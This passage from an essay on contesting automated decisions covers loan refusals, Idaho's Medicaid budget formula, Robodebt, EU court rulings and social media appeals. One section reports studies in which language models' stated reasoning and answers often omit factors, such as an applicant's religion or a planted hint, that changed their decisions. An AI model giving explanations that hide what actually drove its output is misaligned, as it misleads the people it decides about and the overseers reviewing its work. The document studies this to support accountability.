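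Both researchers also contributed to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a study of what an honest explanation reveals. Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other people. They prove that SHAP values and anchors are uninformative in this sense if the model can be an arbitrarily complex decision tree, and informative if the recipient knows that the tree applies only a few tests in a row. Counterfactuals become informative if the recipient knows that small changes in the data cannot shift the score abruptly. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by adding reliable information about how simple or stable its model is. These results matter less to the nurse's own case, because a true counterfactual about the telephone bill gives her what she needs even if it reveals nothing about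 other applicants.

### When a language model gives the reasons

A lender could also give the nurse's file to a language model and have it make the decision and write the refusal letter. Many such models generate a chain of reasoning before they answer. Experiments have found that this reasoning often omits something that changed the result, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached it.

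Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They created pairs of applications that differed in one characteristic and counted how often the decision changed. Another language model checked whether the tested model's reasoning cited that characteristic as a reason for the decision. The researchers flagged a characteristic if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

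In 2,500 synthetic loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion affected Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. The rejected applicant would have received a letter about his debts in which every figure was correct, and he would have had no reason to suspect that religion played a part.

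The effects were small, and the models often cited the characteristics that influenced them. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. But their method tests the kind of decision an applicant might face, whereas most research on stated reasoning uses exam questions.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models whose developers publish the trained networks, first without help and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced and used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across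 models. For the hint about an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5%.

These rates depend on how researchers measure them. A different procedure for judging the same cases gave 82.6%. Young cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues that found 39% for the model DeepSeek-R1, while he found 74.8%. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and its developer may have updated the model in the meantime.

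Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Companies often hide the reasoning from users. The table gives his results for five of the models and the average for all 12.

| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
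| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of acknowledging the hint in the main test, but its answers hardly ever mentioned it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases influenced by a hint. The hint was acknowledged only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

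A refusal letter corresponds to the model's answer, so an applicant who sees only the letter may miss most of the model's reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because Young asked the models to choose an option, while a lender would ask for reasons, which might produce fuller answers. The models also date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse. Even so, a lender that uses a language model should keep the hidden reasoning and give it to whoever reviews the case, though that reasoning may be incomplete too.

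*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to how such studies measure faithfulness. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a simple word search can also mislead because the reasoning may mention a hint that had no influence. The objection is sound if the aim is to find out whether the stated steps contributed to the answer, but it does little to help a rejected applicant. If the lender's letter correctly describes three minor considerations and omits the decisive one, she will contest the minor ones.

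### What a test requires

An examiner can test whether the telephone bill mattered without trusting the model's explanation of its decision. She can run the nurse's application with the bill and again without it, repeating each version many times because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If the model refuses the loan in 45 of 50 runs with the bill and in 10 of 50 without it, the bill made a large difference, whatever reason the lender gave.

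Such a test is possible only if the lender has kept the right records.

| What the examiner wants to know | How she can test it | What the lender must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the explanation describes the data actually used | Compare it with the stored input | The input at the time of the decision, with the source of each item |
| Whether the system really produced this result | Run the same input again | The version of the model, its settings and any instructions or random seed |
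| Whether the stated reason mattered | Change that item and rerun | A working copy of the model |
| Whether an unstated factor mattered | Change that factor and rerun | A working copy, and a list of everything the model received |

In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) say that people can contest a decision only if it can be reproduced. Their recommendations followed a workshop with US officials, technology companies and advocates. They ask agencies to track versions of their systems and to document the training data, the assumptions and every later change. They also say that in some disputes the challengers' experts will need to examine the code and data, and that contractors should not be able to prevent this by claiming trade secrecy. A lender that rents a language model over the internet may struggle to meet these conditions. If the provider replaces the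 model, as Young suspects happened with DeepSeek-R1, nobody can rerun the loan applications that were refused using the old one.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for instance by comparing how it treats men and women. This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination. In a dispute over one refusal, though, the explanation commits the lender to a position. If the lender blames the nurse's short time in her job, and a rerun shows that a longer time would not have changed the decision, she has evidence that the lender did not explain the procedure "actually applied", as the CJEU requires.

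A lender's staff could test a random sample of decision letters, without waiting for complaints, by rerunning each decision with the stated reason changed. This would catch many stated reasons that made no difference to the result, which counts against the claim that only individual challenges expose false explanations. But the staff would have to want to find these errors, and rerunning a decision would not show that the applicant's data was wrong, for example that a telephone bill on file belonged to someone else.

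### The Idaho budget formula

Disabled people in Idaho exposed a faulty formula by suing the state. They were adults with developmental disabilities who qualified for institutional care under Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, but lived at home or in the community. Each year the state's Department of Health and Welfare capped its spending on each of them. In 2011 it cut some of these budgets, by as much as 42% according to the complaint reported by Courthouse News. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties organisation that represented the plaintiffs, says the department called its reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula.

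The calculation was simple. An assessor visited the person, ticked boxes on a form of about six pages and entered the results into a computer. The software began with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. The department attached the form and the calculation to the notice it sent her. The figures accurately showed the arithmetic, but she could not tell from them whether $3,190.68 was a sensible amount to subtract.

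The court blocked the cuts and ordered the department to let the plaintiffs copy documents behind the calculation, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2015. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) sets out what the lawsuit brought to light. The department had started with 3,512 records of participants from 2009 and 2010, and had discarded about 1,300 of them as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. In the end the statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. (The court put the unused share at 66%, which fits only the records left after the first discard.)

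The department replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically significant result. Judge Lynn Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and a lack of quality control. For example, one region was substantially underrepresented. The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, but the department had never checked how many budgets were insufficient. It also had not recalculated the formula each year, although it knew it should. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing during the case.

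The department had also abolished a procedure in which an employee reconsidered the software's figure. While the procedure existed, 62% of reconsidered budgets rose. This result, which was in the department's own files, was a strong warning about the formula. The share of all budgets that were too low may have been lower than 62%, since people with the worst cuts probably had the most reason to ask for reconsideration.

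The remaining appeals could hardly correct the errors. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which the department had not defined, and did not have to give reasons for refusing. Much of the calculation depended on a booklet in which assessors scored everyday skills and behaviour, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could see their scores but could not use the booklet at a hearing, because its publisher wanted to protect its copyright and keep the questions confidential. Winmill concluded that this made it impossible to prove a scoring error. He suggested a court order that would have kept the booklet confidential while letting participants present the relevant pages.

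In March 2016 he ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in breach of due process. He gave the department 90 days to submit plans to improve and regularly test the formula, define its standard for appeals, let participants use the booklet, and ensure that each had a suitable representative. The parties settled that year, but according to the ACLU of Idaho's page on the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to introduce a fair new system. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who works with the parties, to speed things up.

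The plaintiffs could not have found the bad records by reading their notices. They needed lawyers, a court to force disclosure, and an expert to analyse the formula. The court ordered the state to pay the $400,234.26 in fees that the lawyers had earned by then. An honest internal test could have found the same fault for much less, and the department had the data to run one.

### How separate challenges reveal a common fault

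Sixteen people brought the Idaho case on behalf of about 3,600, so a successful challenge could change the formula for everyone. Most challenges concern one person, and an organisation can correct many individual errors without noticing that they have the same cause. Suppose the nurse's lender refuses 2,000 applicants in a month, and the credit bureau has wrongly recorded a previous tenant's debt against 100 of them. If one in 20 of those 100 complains, the lender receives five complaints. Five employees each correct one file and treat the error as isolated.

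If the lender records the cause of every correction in one place, it can see that five corrections in a single month involved previous tenants' debts. It can then search its other refusals for debts that the bureau matched by address alone, and find the 95 people who did not complain. Reviewers therefore have to record why they changed a decision as well as the new result. A lender that settles a complaint by granting the loan "as a gesture of goodwill" has no record of what caused the error.

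Some faults are too small to detect in a single case. Claude Sonnet 4's bias toward applicants from minority religions changed the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, so most applicants would have received the same decision whatever their religion. Arcuschin and colleagues used 2,500 pairs of applications to detect this effect. A rejected applicant who suspects religious bias could give an examiner reason to run such a test, but rerunning only his application might not reveal the bias.

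Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor how many decisions people challenge and on what grounds. A high rate may mean that an agency should redesign the system or stop using it. *Challenging the Machine*, a Lawfare article about the recommendations, adds that finding systematic errors this way can save money in the long run.

A low rate of challenges is weak evidence that a system works. In the Idaho case, a coordinator who helped participants with their appeals testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and none could have managed an appeal without help. An agency that counted only their complaints might have concluded that they were satisfied. To learn how common an error is, an agency also has to check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

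## Whether a decision too complex to explain can still be challenged

An expert with access to Idaho's records could take the budget formula apart step by step. Some newer systems are so complex that even the engineers who built them cannot give the reasons for a single result. If nobody can explain a decision, it seems that nobody can properly challenge it either. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

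1. A meaningful challenge needs a specific ground, such as a false entry in the file or a forbidden factor.
2. Nobody can find such a ground without knowing how the system reached its decision.
3. Some systems are so complex that nobody can know how they reached a decision.
4. So nobody can meaningfully challenge the decisions of those systems.

Some critics argue that organisations should not use systems whose decisions are too complex to explain to decide about loans, benefits or jobs, because people should be able to challenge any decision that seriously affects their lives.

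Knowing how a system reached its decision can mean knowing which information decided the case, or knowing why the model gives that information so much weight. An employee who reruns the nurse's application without the telephone bill learns that the bill led to the refusal, though she may have no idea why one small debt matters so much. People can often get the first kind of knowledge even about very complex models, as long as someone can run them. Perhaps nobody has the second kind, but many challenges succeed without it. The argument works only for challenges that need knowledge nobody can get.

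### Secrecy, lack of expertise and inherent opacity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), a study of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first arises when companies or states keep a system secret, and the second when people lack the technical training to understand it. The third arises from the way machine-learning models work and the scale at which organisations use them.

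Only this inherent opacity supports the claim that nobody can know how a system reached its decision. SAS knew how it had calculated the Houston teachers' scores, and a court could have ordered it to show an expert the calculation. CK probably couldn't have done much with Dun & Bradstreet's formula by herself, but the expert the Vienna court appointed could have used it to check her score.

Inherent opacity is different because disclosure and expertise don't remove it. Suppose the nurse's lender uses a model made of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants by up to six questions in a row, so it can have 64 endpoints, and the whole model can have 32,000. Each endpoint has a small number, and the model adds up the 500 numbers that apply to the nurse to get her score. An engineer can follow the nurse's data through all 500 trees and confirm exactly how the model calculated 12%, but still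 can't say in a few sentences why the answer is 12% and not 8%.

The same engineer could discover that the computer had run the wrong version of the model or added the numbers incorrectly. So even when a model is inherently too opaque to explain, an applicant can still challenge the decision on the ground that the lender misapplied its own rule.

A company may also call its system too complex to explain when it just prefers not to explain it. The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the duty to explain applies however complex the operations are, which leaves little room for this excuse.

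### Two courts on systems that teach themselves

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled on a law that allowed public authorities to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone (decision 2018-765 DC). The parliamentarians who challenged the law objected that some algorithms revise the rules they apply, so an authority might not know the rules behind its own decisions. The Council upheld the law but set limits that largely meet this objection. Under paragraph 71, an authority must have enough command of the algorithm and its changes to give the person a detailed and intelligible explanation of how the algorithm processed her case. The authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

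The Council applied a similar rule to secrecy. An authority that decides by algorithm must say so, and must describe the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. Under paragraph 70, the authority may not decide by that algorithm alone if describing those features would reveal a protected secret. An official who handles an appeal to the authority may not rely exclusively on the algorithm. If the case goes to court, the judge can demand information about how the algorithm works.

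However, an authority can approve a change to a model without understanding the model. It could train a large neural network, test it, approve it and never let it change again. The network would pass the Council's test on self-revision because it would no longer revise its own rules. But the authority might still be unable to explain in detail how the network had treated one person, and so fail the duty to explain.

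The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a similar question in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about air passengers. An EU directive requires each member state to have a passenger information unit, which receives booking data from airlines and searches it for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A computer compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria". If it reports a match (a "hit"), a member of the unit must review it before passing it to the police or another authority. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the national law implementing the directive.

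In paragraph 194 the CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. This holding depends on the directive's wording, so it does not automatically apply to a lender. The reasoning in paragraph 195 is more general. The Court wrote that because artificial intelligence is opaque, "it might be impossible to understand the reason" for a hit. Using such technology could make the human review and the monitoring of lawfulness redundant, and might deprive passengers of an effective court remedy, particularly if they want to show discrimination.

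The Court used cautious words ("might", "may", "liable to"), and lawyers disagree about how much it prohibited. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, reads the two paragraphs together as a de facto ban on machine learning wherever it leaves people without an effective remedy. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, argues that the Court prohibited only systems that change their criteria without human involvement or are too opaque for an effective remedy. He warns that security agencies could get around this by choosing "the right AI systems", such as ones that give satisfactory reasons or learn under human supervision.

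Thönnes's narrower reading fits the text better. The Court did not find that every machine-learning model is impossible to challenge, and its objection to changing criteria does not apply to a model that stays fixed after training. But Kuşkonmaz argues persuasively that, because the Court linked opacity to the right to a remedy, an authority could not satisfy that right with an abstract mathematical account of its model that does not help a passenger or a judge.

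Even with fixed criteria, a passenger may learn little at first. Under paragraph 210, she must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that she can decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not show her the criteria at that stage. In Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023), Brouwer asks how a passenger could judge her chances of proving discrimination without knowing the criteria. The Court's answer, in paragraph 211, is that once the passenger sues, the judge is entitled to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger is entitled to do the same unless state security is at risk.

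### An accusation and a forecast

Some decisions are easy to rebut without any knowledge of the system. Suppose a university's software reports that a language model wrote a student's essay. The accusation concerns something that has already happened, so the student can answer it with dated drafts and notes, a form of what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence.

The university then has to weigh her drafts against the software's report, and to do this it needs to know the software's error rate more than how the software works. Suppose language models wrote 50 out of 1,000 essays, and the software flags 45 of these along with 19 (2%) of the 950 essays that students wrote themselves. Of the 64 students flagged, 19 are innocent, or about 30%. With so many false accusations, a convincing set of drafts should clear the student even if nobody can explain what the software detected.

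A forecast is harder to rebut. If the lender puts the nurse's risk of falling behind at 12%, she cannot point to any present fact that proves she will repay. Even repaying a loan from another bank might not prove the forecast wrong, because the first lender could reply that it had expected 88 out of every 100 such borrowers to repay.

| Decision | What could refute it | What the person has to know |
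|---|---|---|
| Software accuses a student of submitting an essay by a language model | Dated drafts and notes | Which essay the accusation concerns |
| A camera system identifies a man as a shoplifter | Proof that he was somewhere else | The time and place of the theft |
| A program finds that a claimant lives with a partner and stops her benefit | The partner's lease on another flat, or a neighbour's statement | What the program found, and for which dates |
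| A lender's model puts an applicant's risk at 12% | No single present fact, though false data or missing facts may undermine it | The data, and which facts the model ignored |
| A program ranks a job applicant 40th out of 200 | A comparison with the applicants ranked above her | The criteria, and something about the other applicants |

The nurse can nevertheless challenge the forecast without understanding the model. She can correct the data, or point out that she has just signed a permanent contract. A regulator could also look at how earlier forecasts turned out. Suppose the lender gave loans to 1,000 people whose estimated risk was between 9% and 10%. If the estimates were accurate, about 95 of them would have fallen behind, but only 50 did. The model seems to exaggerate the risk of people near the threshold, and an applicant with an estimate of 12% may belong below it. The lender can't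 run the same check on applicants above the threshold, because it refused them and never saw whether they would have repaid.

Some errors would escape all of these methods. The nurse's data might be correct and complete, and the model accurate on average, yet it might combine her career break, night-shift pay and recent move in a way that is wrong for people like her. If few such people have borrowed from the lender, its records will not show the mistake. To find it, someone would have to understand why the model treats this combination as risky, and with 500 trees perhaps nobody can. The argument from complexity succeeds here because the decision is a forecast about an unusual person.

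### Challenging a system that nobody can explain

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, tentatively suggests that when nobody can explain a system's inner workings, the ability to contest its results may be an acceptable substitute for an explanation. He points out that a person can call a decision wrong or unfair without knowing exactly how the system made it. He also suggests three ways organisations can make such challenges possible.

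One option is for a person to treat the system's output as only one piece of evidence, alongside her own judgement and the objections of the person concerned. Another is to ask users during development whether the results seem accurate and fair. A third is to use each challenge as an error signal that trains the system to avoid similar results. Walmsley compares this with music services that adjust their recommendations when a listener dislikes a song.

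He admits the comparison with music is limited. A music service and its listeners both want good recommendations, while a state and the defendant it sentences want different things. The same problem arises with loans, because almost every rejected applicant would like a different answer. If the lender's model learned from every complaint, it would learn to approve everybody. Someone first has to sort justified complaints from unjustified ones, which is difficult without an explanation, and the feedback was supposed to avoid that difficulty. A better model would also come too late for the nurse, who is contesting a decision the lender has already made.

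Walmsley mentions that lenders can also get feedback from whether borrowers repay loans despite predictions that they would not. This doesn't rely on complaints, but the lender must approve some people whom the model would refuse. It could approve a small random sample of them and accept the losses. Otherwise, it would keep learning only from the people it already trusts.

Walmsley's suggestion works best against faults that affect whole groups. An examiner can use statistics to reveal a pattern of racial discrimination without explaining any single result. Walmsley concedes that discrimination in one decision is harder to confirm, because the decision-maker can usually find some plausible defence. A rejected loan applicant can allege discrimination, but if the lender blames his debts, he may be unable to answer without knowing what influenced the result.

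Instead of explaining the decision, other researchers would test whether it complied with the rules. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an organisation translate its legal duties into precise rules that a computer can check. If someone contests a decision, an examiner compares the records of that decision with those rules.

Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa first told Germany's competition authority that the algorithm had acted autonomously, but the authority did not accept this as a defence. The airline cleared itself by showing that passengers had already booked the cheaper seats and that the price range for each class of seat was comparable to previous years. Aler Tubella and colleagues derive two rules from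 the case. The airline must sell out each cheaper class before offering a more expensive one, and prices in a class may differ by no more than 30% from the class's average on the same route and day over the past five years. Anyone with the sales records can check whether the airline followed both rules without understanding the algorithm.

Such rules need complete records and must concern things that someone can observe. "Do not sell the expensive seats first" is such a rule, but "do not refuse applicants whose true risk is below 10%" is not, because nobody can observe a person's true risk. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their approach to work best where regulation is clear and concerns the behaviour of the system itself. They also accept that people need a good explanation to decide whether to contest a decision, so their method replaces the explanation only when the contested decision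 is examined.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes that examination as a dialogue. It assumes that nobody can see inside the system and requires the organisation to justify its decision as well as explain it. If a lender says it refused an applicant because of his age, it has explained the refusal. To justify it, the lender would have to show that its policy allows refusal on that ground, for instance because the loan must end before the applicant retires.

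In the dialogue, the organisation first asserts its decision, and the affected person denies it, which amounts to asking why. The organisation must then give a reason for the decision, and the person can dispute that reason or present a stronger one. She might say that the facts are wrong, that the organisation has misread its own rule, or that it approved somebody with the same characteristics. A side loses when it can no longer give a strong enough answer.

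Suppose the lender's only remaining justification is its model's estimate that the nurse's risk is 12%. She denies that the estimate is right, and neither side can show why the model produced it. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. The model's complexity helps the lender if the nurse must show that the estimate is wrong, but hurts the lender if it must show that the estimate is sound for someone like her. Dignum and colleagues leave the strength of many arguments to the context, so their procedure does not settle who has that burden. But it does show that people can challenge a decision no one can explain, provided that an organisation must withdraw a decision it cannot justify.

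### Whether people are easier to explain

A different objection is that the argument from complexity would also count against human decisions. Nobody can trace the events in a loan officer's brain that led her to refuse an application, and the reasons she gives may not be her real ones. Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), therefore suspect a double standard. People usually accept an explanation of a human decision that refers to the person's beliefs and aims, and Zerilli and colleagues see no reason to require a deeper explanation of a machine's decision.

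Still, a challenger has more ways to contest a human decision. The nurse's lawyer can ask a loan officer why the telephone bill mattered and whether she would have refused a man with the same record. Her answers may be inaccurate, but they commit her to a position that the lawyer can test. The nurse can also ask for a different officer, who may not share the first one's prejudices. Sending the case back to the same model with the same data would repeat the result. A lender that uses one model everywhere also makes the same mistake about everyone in the nurse's position.

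A complex model that someone can run may be easier to challenge than a person when the aim is to find out whether a particular fact changed the result. An examiner can rerun the nurse's application with and without the bill, but a loan officer asked to decide it again would remember the case.

People can challenge a decision without a complete account of what happened inside the decision-maker. Courts have long reviewed human decisions by looking at the stated reasons, the evidence and the procedure. This does not show that people can challenge every opaque decision, because some human decisions may be practically impossible to challenge too. If a manager rejects a job applicant on a "gut feeling" and keeps no notes, the applicant may have nothing specific to dispute, so such decisions are a poor standard for automated ones.

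Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, also think that critics wrongly demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar ones, such as science policy decisions. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision about a person was unjustified, but consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because errors that only an explanation would reveal go uncounted when nobody gives one.

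Rarity also matters less if explanations cost little. A lender can tell every rejected applicant which data counted most against her at little cost per letter, so this may be worthwhile even if it exposes an error in only one case out of 500. The argument about rarity is stronger against a duty to use only models that humans fully understand, because that would cost more.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want, and considers judging them by their outcomes instead. This would be a good way to detect a model that refuses too many women or overestimates risk near the threshold. But good overall figures don't help an applicant whom the model has wrongly refused.

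Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, give a reason to avoid opaque systems that does not depend on errors. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers know and how they act, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. On this view, a lender that does not know what its model relied on might have failed to consider the nurse properly even if the refusal was correct. This supports the critics' further step, but in a less absolute form, because Grant and colleagues treat such a violation as a weighty consideration against opaque systems that other considerations could outweigh.

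### Using a simpler model

The dispute would matter less if organisations could choose models that people understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An interpretable model is one that a person can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points system, so it needs no post-hoc explanation. Rudin argued that when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income and age, interpretable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief.

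One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for US judges. According to Walmsley, the score draws on 137 questions, and the company that owns the program treats the calculation as a trade secret. Rudin compared COMPAS with a list of three rules that a computer had derived from data on defendants in Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS.

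A defendant can challenge these rules in ways that COMPAS does not allow. If the court's file lists four earlier offences and he has committed only three, he can see that the error matters. A 19-year-old man can see that the prediction would be different if he were a woman, and can argue that a court should not treat him as dangerous because of his age and sex. Whether he wins depends on the law, but he can identify these grounds for a challenge without an expert.

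Later comparisons support Rudin for many kinds of data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared interpretable models with common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets, training models 68,500 times in all, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The interpretable models were additive, meaning that each input contributes separately to the result and a reader can see its contribution on a graph.

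Some evidence favours opaque models. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that TabPFN, a large neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, predicted better than established methods on data sets with up to 10,000 rows. A lender with few past borrowers might therefore gain accuracy from an opaque model. Short rules also work poorly on photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means little alone. An employer who wants software to assess application letters cannot easily replace a language model with a points system.

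For an ordinary loan based on income, debts and payment history, however, an organisation that insists on an opaque model should have to show what it gains. It could train an interpretable model on the same records and compare the two. If they are equally accurate, the lender loses almost nothing by meeting the critics' demand. If the opaque model prevents many bad loans, the lender has an argument for keeping it, though this will disadvantage the people it wrongly refuses.

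### Robodebt

A simple calculation can also be very hard to challenge. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A computer divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported while receiving benefits, the government could demand repayment.

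Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half of the year and received benefits for the other half, when she truthfully reported earning nothing. Her income for the year was A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she had reported no income. The government would then claim that it had overpaid her, although she had received exactly what the law allowed.

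Dividing 26,000 by 26 is simple, but checking the division would not have helped her, because the error was the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight. To refute the debt, she had to prove her actual earnings with payslips or bank statements that could be several years old. Before Robodebt, officials had often asked employers for such records. The scheme shifted this work to people who no longer had the papers, or whose employers had closed. Many also did not realise from the letters that the government had averaged their income.

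The scheme also had a legal flaw, because an average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, set aside several debts for this reason. The government did not appeal his decisions, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not rely on them. The government conceded the point in November 2019, when Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement in 2021. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

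Robodebt counts against treating an interpretable model as a complete remedy. It does not refute the argument from complexity, which allows that other things can also prevent a challenge. A clear letter saying "we assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight" would have alerted the student to the mistake, but she would still have needed the payslips, or a rule that made the government prove the debt.

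### One cause, several failures

Complexity is dangerous partly because it can disable several safeguards at once. In paragraph 195, the CJEU feared for three checks: human review, monitoring by data protection officials and a remedy in court. Each depends on someone being able to tell a justified hit from an unjustified one, which may be impossible if nobody can find out why the program selected a passenger.

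Suppose the program wrongly selects 1,000 passengers, and each of the three checks on its own would miss 20% of these errors. If the checks fail independently, together they will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the errors, leaving eight passengers under suspicion. If all three fail in the same cases, because nobody can understand those hits, they will miss 200. An authority that doesn't check whether its safeguards share a weakness could therefore underestimate the number of missed errors by a factor of 25.

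Kuşkonmaz concludes from the judgment that having a human in the loop does not fully solve the problem of opacity. This matters especially in passenger screening because the program makes many mistakes. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), whether the system is appropriate "depends essentially" on the human check working properly. A reviewer cannot carry out that check knowing only that the computer reported a hit.

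At least one safeguard therefore has to work without anyone understanding the model. The student accused of cheating has such a safeguard if a teacher reads her drafts, and the nurse has one if an employee checks with the telephone company. The French rule on appeals partly provides one by forbidding officials to rely on the algorithm alone, but an official who has no other way to estimate a risk may read the file, find nothing decisive and still follow the algorithm.

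The CJEU set a stricter standard for screening passengers. Under paragraph 204, the unit must not pass on a hit if the review finds nothing that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion. The reviewer does not have to prove that the program was wrong, so the rule protects passengers even when no one understands how the program works.

It also makes an opaque system much less useful. Walmsley reports the philosopher Scott Robbins's argument that organisations often use machine learning because they do not already know which considerations matter. A reviewer who discards every hit she can't find her own reason for also discards the patterns that only the machine could detect. If she accepts those hits on trust instead, her review adds nothing in the cases where the passenger needs it most.

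## How often people appeal and what appeals change

Social media platforms in the EU have to publish how many people challenge their decisions and how many of the challenges succeed. Some private health insurers in the US have to report similar figures to the government. Few people appeal when they are refused medical care, but most of those appeals succeed. Social media users file tens of millions of complaints every six months, and platforms reverse a large share of the challenged decisions. These reversals alone do not show how many of the original decisions were wrong.

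### Complaints on social media

When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to send the user a statement of reasons and to let her complain. She can also turn to an independent out-of-court body. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts 630 million statements of reasons that eight large platforms sent to a public EU database in the second half of 2025.

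TikTok used fully automated means in 91% of its cases. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. The degree of automation on other platforms is unclear. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation in their periodic reports, but they marked no entries in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as manual and handled practically all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

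According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The rate was 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. Services define a complaint differently, so these rates do not show which services decide more accurately. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

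Some of these complaints may give no reasons. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does not let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies any breach and says it has changed its appeal tools. An appeal without reasons can still expose obvious mistakes, but it gives a user who quoted a slur to criticise it no way to say so.

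### Disputes before an outside body

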